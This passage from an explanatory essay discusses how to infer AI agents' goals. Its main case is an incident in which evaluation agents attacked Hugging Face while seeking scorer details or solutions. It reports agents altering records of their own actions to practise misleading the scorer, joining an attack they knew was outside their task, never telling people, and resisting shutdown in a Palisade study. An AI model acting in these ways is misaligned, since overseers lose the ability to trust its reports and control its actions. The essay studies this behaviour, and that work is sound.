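| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
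| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These labels hardly separate the two explanations, since at least 86 of the 100 agents must have expressed both of the top two motives. The AI model also picked a main motive for each agent, which was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the labels carefully. They say the two motives were often hard to tell apart, and that some agents may have wanted the records for reasons other than copying a solution.

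Their conclusion that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer seems right for the group as a whole. It rests more on the agents continuing after they had the answers than on the 60% figure. The evidence is much weaker for any single agent.

### How good was the evidence?

OpenAI supplied all the data. On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which turned out to cover roughly 30% of the relevant activity. They received many more on the third visit. To check the larger set, they tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their senders. They found the exact action that sent 93 of them and the probable sender of six more.

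The heavy use of AI in the analysis is a bigger concern. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading, was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. It also often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which could make the agents' motives look better than they were. The investigators found no case of it deliberately misleading them, but they could not rule this out.

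In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also altered the record of some of their own actions to practise misleading the scorer. Every alteration the investigators found was a small and obvious test. More skilful alterations would have been harder to find, so the ones they found are weak evidence of how many they missed. Still, small alterations in 7% of the transcripts are very unlikely to have produced the pattern in the rest.

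The investigators' independence had limits too. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so the rest are paraphrased. Wijk and colleagues took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

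### AI systems that misread one another

The agents were also trying to understand other systems. They imagined a scorer that would read their transcripts and infer whether they had cheated, and they chose their actions based on how they would look to it. This kind of nested modelling can multiply the computation needed to reach an answer, but the agents relied on a guess. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI used no such check, so the guess was wrong, and any agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had.

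This mistake could easily mislead a recogniser. Suppose that submitting the flag takes one step and the attack takes 200. A recogniser with an accurate model of how the test is scored, using extra-cost scoring with β = 0.1, gives "wants to pass the test" a weight of exp(−19.9), or about two in a billion. If the list also includes "wants access to Hugging Face for its own sake", that goal has no extra cost and gets almost all the probability. In the earlier grid example, the recogniser went wrong because its map lacked a wall. Here its map is accurate, but an observer can explain the detour only by knowing that the actors wrongly believed the short route was blocked.

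The agents also had to interpret one another. One came across an account that was attacking Hugging Face and inferred that another agent probably controlled it and might be looking for hidden records. It judged this malicious and stayed away. Its inference about the goal was probably correct. Most of the others also knew that the attack was outside their task, but joined in anyway. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." So an AI system that recognises a harmful goal in another system may still help. A search of all the transcripts found only between three and six agents that considered telling a person, and none of them did.

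Even knowing which agent had done what was difficult. One agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action nobody wanted. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The agent that had started the message board seems to have thought the others had discovered messaging independently, though they had mostly found its messages. Until their third visit, the investigators similarly mistook the name of a leading agent for that of a project phase.

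### Changing the situation

Two goals that lead to the same behaviour in one situation may lead to different behaviour in another, so an experimenter can change one feature of the situation at a time and see which goal fits the behaviour. The table shows the behaviour we would expect from each of three possible goals if somebody repeated the ExploitGym test in a closed copy of the environment, with agents that had already worked out their flags.

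| Change to the situation | Wants to learn how the scorer works | Wants a solution to copy | Wants access for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents learn that the right flag is enough | Stops | Stops | Continues |
| The private data hold solutions but nothing about scoring | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| The private data explain the scoring but hold no solutions | Continues | Stops | Continues |

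(In the last two rows, the agents know what the data contain.) Each goal predicts a different column, so the three tests together could distinguish the goals. Nobody has reported running the tests. About 95% of the agents in the incident came from a research model that the investigators couldn't use, and OpenAI said its own researchers no longer had access to it either.

Google DeepMind researchers did use this method on a different question. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had given models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models disabled the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but the models might instead have been giving priority to finishing the problems. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) changed the instructions to make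 clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. The models they tested then stopped resisting the shutdown.

A model trying to survive would have had just as much reason to resist after the change, so this is good evidence against self-preservation as the main motive in that set-up. It doesn't show how the same models would behave with more at stake, or how other models would behave. The method also works only if the model treats the test like the real thing. If a model behaves better because it recognises a test, changing the situation mostly shows how it behaves in tests.

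### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

We can ask how far a system behaves as if it had a goal before asking which goal it has. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a way to measure this in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system when this helps us predict what it does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much assuming a goal improves those predictions.

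In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row of squares with a piece of cheese to its left or right, and moves one way or the other. The cheese is worth +1 to it and missing the cheese −1. For every level of competence, from always missing the cheese to always getting it, they construct the most random behaviour that achieves that level. With a single decision, this gives the familiar formula in which the probability of a move is proportional to exp(β · its value). They then pick the β that predicts the mouse best and compare this prediction with chance:

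MEG = max over β of (average ln p_β(move)) − ln(1/n).

Here p_β(move) is the probability that the formula gives to the mouse's actual move, and *n* is the number of moves available. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best β makes p_β 0.8 for a move towards it and 0.2 for a move away. The average of ln p_β is then 0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 = −0.50. Giving both moves equal probability yields ln(1/2) = −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19.

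The last column below, exp(10 · MEG), shows how many times more probable ten typical moves are under the assumed goal than under chance.

| Share of moves towards the cheese | MEG | Ten moves: times more probable than by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 1,024 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 7 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 0% | 0.69 | 1,024 |

Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score, because half the β then gives the same predictions. So the score, unlike β, doesn't depend on the unit of cost. In the last row, a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always gets it, because the two patterns are equally unlikely to be accidents. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score, but this wouldn't show whether the mouse dislikes cheese or is very bad at getting it, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again.

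If nobody knows what the goal might be, the measure takes the best score over a class of possible goals. MacDermott and colleagues suggest this for a content recommender that might be trying to change its users' preferences in some unknown way. The score depends heavily on which goals the class includes. If one of them is "do exactly what the system did", any perfectly predictable system gets the highest possible score.

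The measure would be hard to apply to the ExploitGym agents. It needs a model of what causes what and a list of the actions available at each step. It would also give similar scores to the goal of understanding the scorer and the goal of finding solutions, since both predict the break-in. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system always scores zero for a goal it cannot affect. If the model of the test were accurate, the agents would score zero for getting past the transcript check, because no such check existed. To detect that goal, the analyst would presumably have to model the test as the agents imagined it.

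MacDermott and colleagues demonstrated their measure only in small experiments. Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, took a more practical approach and measured how fully models use their abilities for a goal people give them. They used a model's performance on small subtasks to estimate how well it could do on a larger task, then compared that estimate with its actual performance. Most models fell short of the estimate, and prompts meant to motivate them made only a moderate difference. Their method measures effort towards a known goal, so it wouldn't reveal a goal that nobody had given the model.

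### Stated reasons as evidence

The investigators' greatest advantage over someone watching a person was that they could read the agents' reasoning, the text a model writes for itself as it works. That reasoning seems to have been fairly candid in this case. At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, yet they wrote openly about these plans there. A search for agents that manipulated their own reasoning to fool the scorer found none.

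Written reasoning might even have provided a warning in time. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the system it now uses to monitor such reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That system wasn't running at the time, and nobody was checking the reasoning.

Henry supports this kind of monitoring but objects that it relies only on what the system writes about itself, which the agents were already trying to edit. That objection is stronger for records of their actions than for their reasoning, since the alterations the investigators found were to the record of what agents had done. More importantly, Henry says that nobody seems to have examined the model's internal computations. A model that behaves well whenever it detects an observer can defeat a test, but it is less clear that it could also hide those computations.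 However, Henry also quotes Google DeepMind researchers who said in December 2025 that most existing techniques for examining them struggle with large models doing long, complicated tasks.

Training can also make written reasoning less informative. If developers penalise a model for writing about shortcuts in its reasoning, it may learn to stop mentioning them without taking fewer of them.

Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 20 out of 100 tasks and mentions it in 18 of those 20. Only 2 of the other 82 tasks contain a shortcut, so when the model mentions none, it probably took none. Now suppose that training teaches it to mention only 8 of the 20. The model takes as many shortcuts as before, but someone who counts the mentions will think they have become less than half as common. Of the 92 tasks where it now mentions no shortcut, 12 contain one, or 13% instead of 2%. An admission is still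 as good evidence of a shortcut as it was before the training, but silence is much weaker evidence that the model didn't take one.

This means that an ExploitGym agent that writes that it wants to fool the scorer probably does want to. Agents rarely wrote plans to deceive people, but that is weaker evidence that they had no such plans, particularly because GPT-5.6 Sol did the searching.

### Do such systems have goals at all?

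Some critics think this whole way of describing AI systems is a mistake. In *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, Salvaggio (2026) complains that the AI industry reads intentions into everything its models do. One of Salvaggio's examples is a former Anthropic researcher who said that the agents attacked Hugging Face as part of a general strategy to understand how they would be graded. Wijk and colleagues came to a similar conclusion after reading the agents' reasoning.

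On Dennett's view, the test for attributing goals to something is whether doing so helps predict what it does, which can be true even of things without minds. In *Obstacles to mindreading*, benwr (2026) gives the examples of a slug on a rock and a tree in a cave. Someone who thinks of the slug as trying to go in a certain direction knows where not to put down a book. Someone who thinks of trees as trying to get their leaves into the sun can plan a garden so that the trees won't block the paths. benwr names three obstacles to predicting things this way: simple opacity, irreducible opacity and instrumental opacity.

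By this standard, attributing goals to the agents was useful in the ExploitGym case. It explains why agents with the right answers went on working, and it predicts that they would have stopped if they had known the answers were enough. Salvaggio's warning is more useful where a goal adds no prediction. For example, some agents wrote that they were helping their "peers" and gave up their own chances of passing. They may have been generally inclined to help. But an OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had taught them to collaborate with other agents in some situations, so they may have treated requests on the message board as instructions. Both accounts predict what the agents did that week, but they make different predictions about a request that would do nobody any good, since only an agent following instructions would have a reason to comply.

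In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (2026), the philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts that current AI systems act for purposes, but argues that these come from outside the systems, whereas living things have purposes of their own. This holds even when a system pursues a goal that its makers didn't intend. Shea doesn't think that only living things could ever have their own purposes. AI systems could develop in that direction, and there are already tiny hints of it, but people could also choose to keep building them as tools.

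Shea thinks the distinction matters for the ethics of AI and for the welfare of AI systems. It matters less to someone trying to stop an attack, because a goal predicts the same next steps wherever it came from. It also doesn't show whether the attack was peculiar to this test. If the agents attacked Hugging Face only because their tasks were impossible and they misunderstood the scoring, better tasks and clearer rules might prevent another attack. If training has made the model ready to get around any obstacle to a good score, it will probably do similar things in other work. On Shea's view, the purpose would come from outside in both cases. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions that would help decide between these explanations: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, how it arose in training, and whether the agents would have behaved worse in other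 circumstances.
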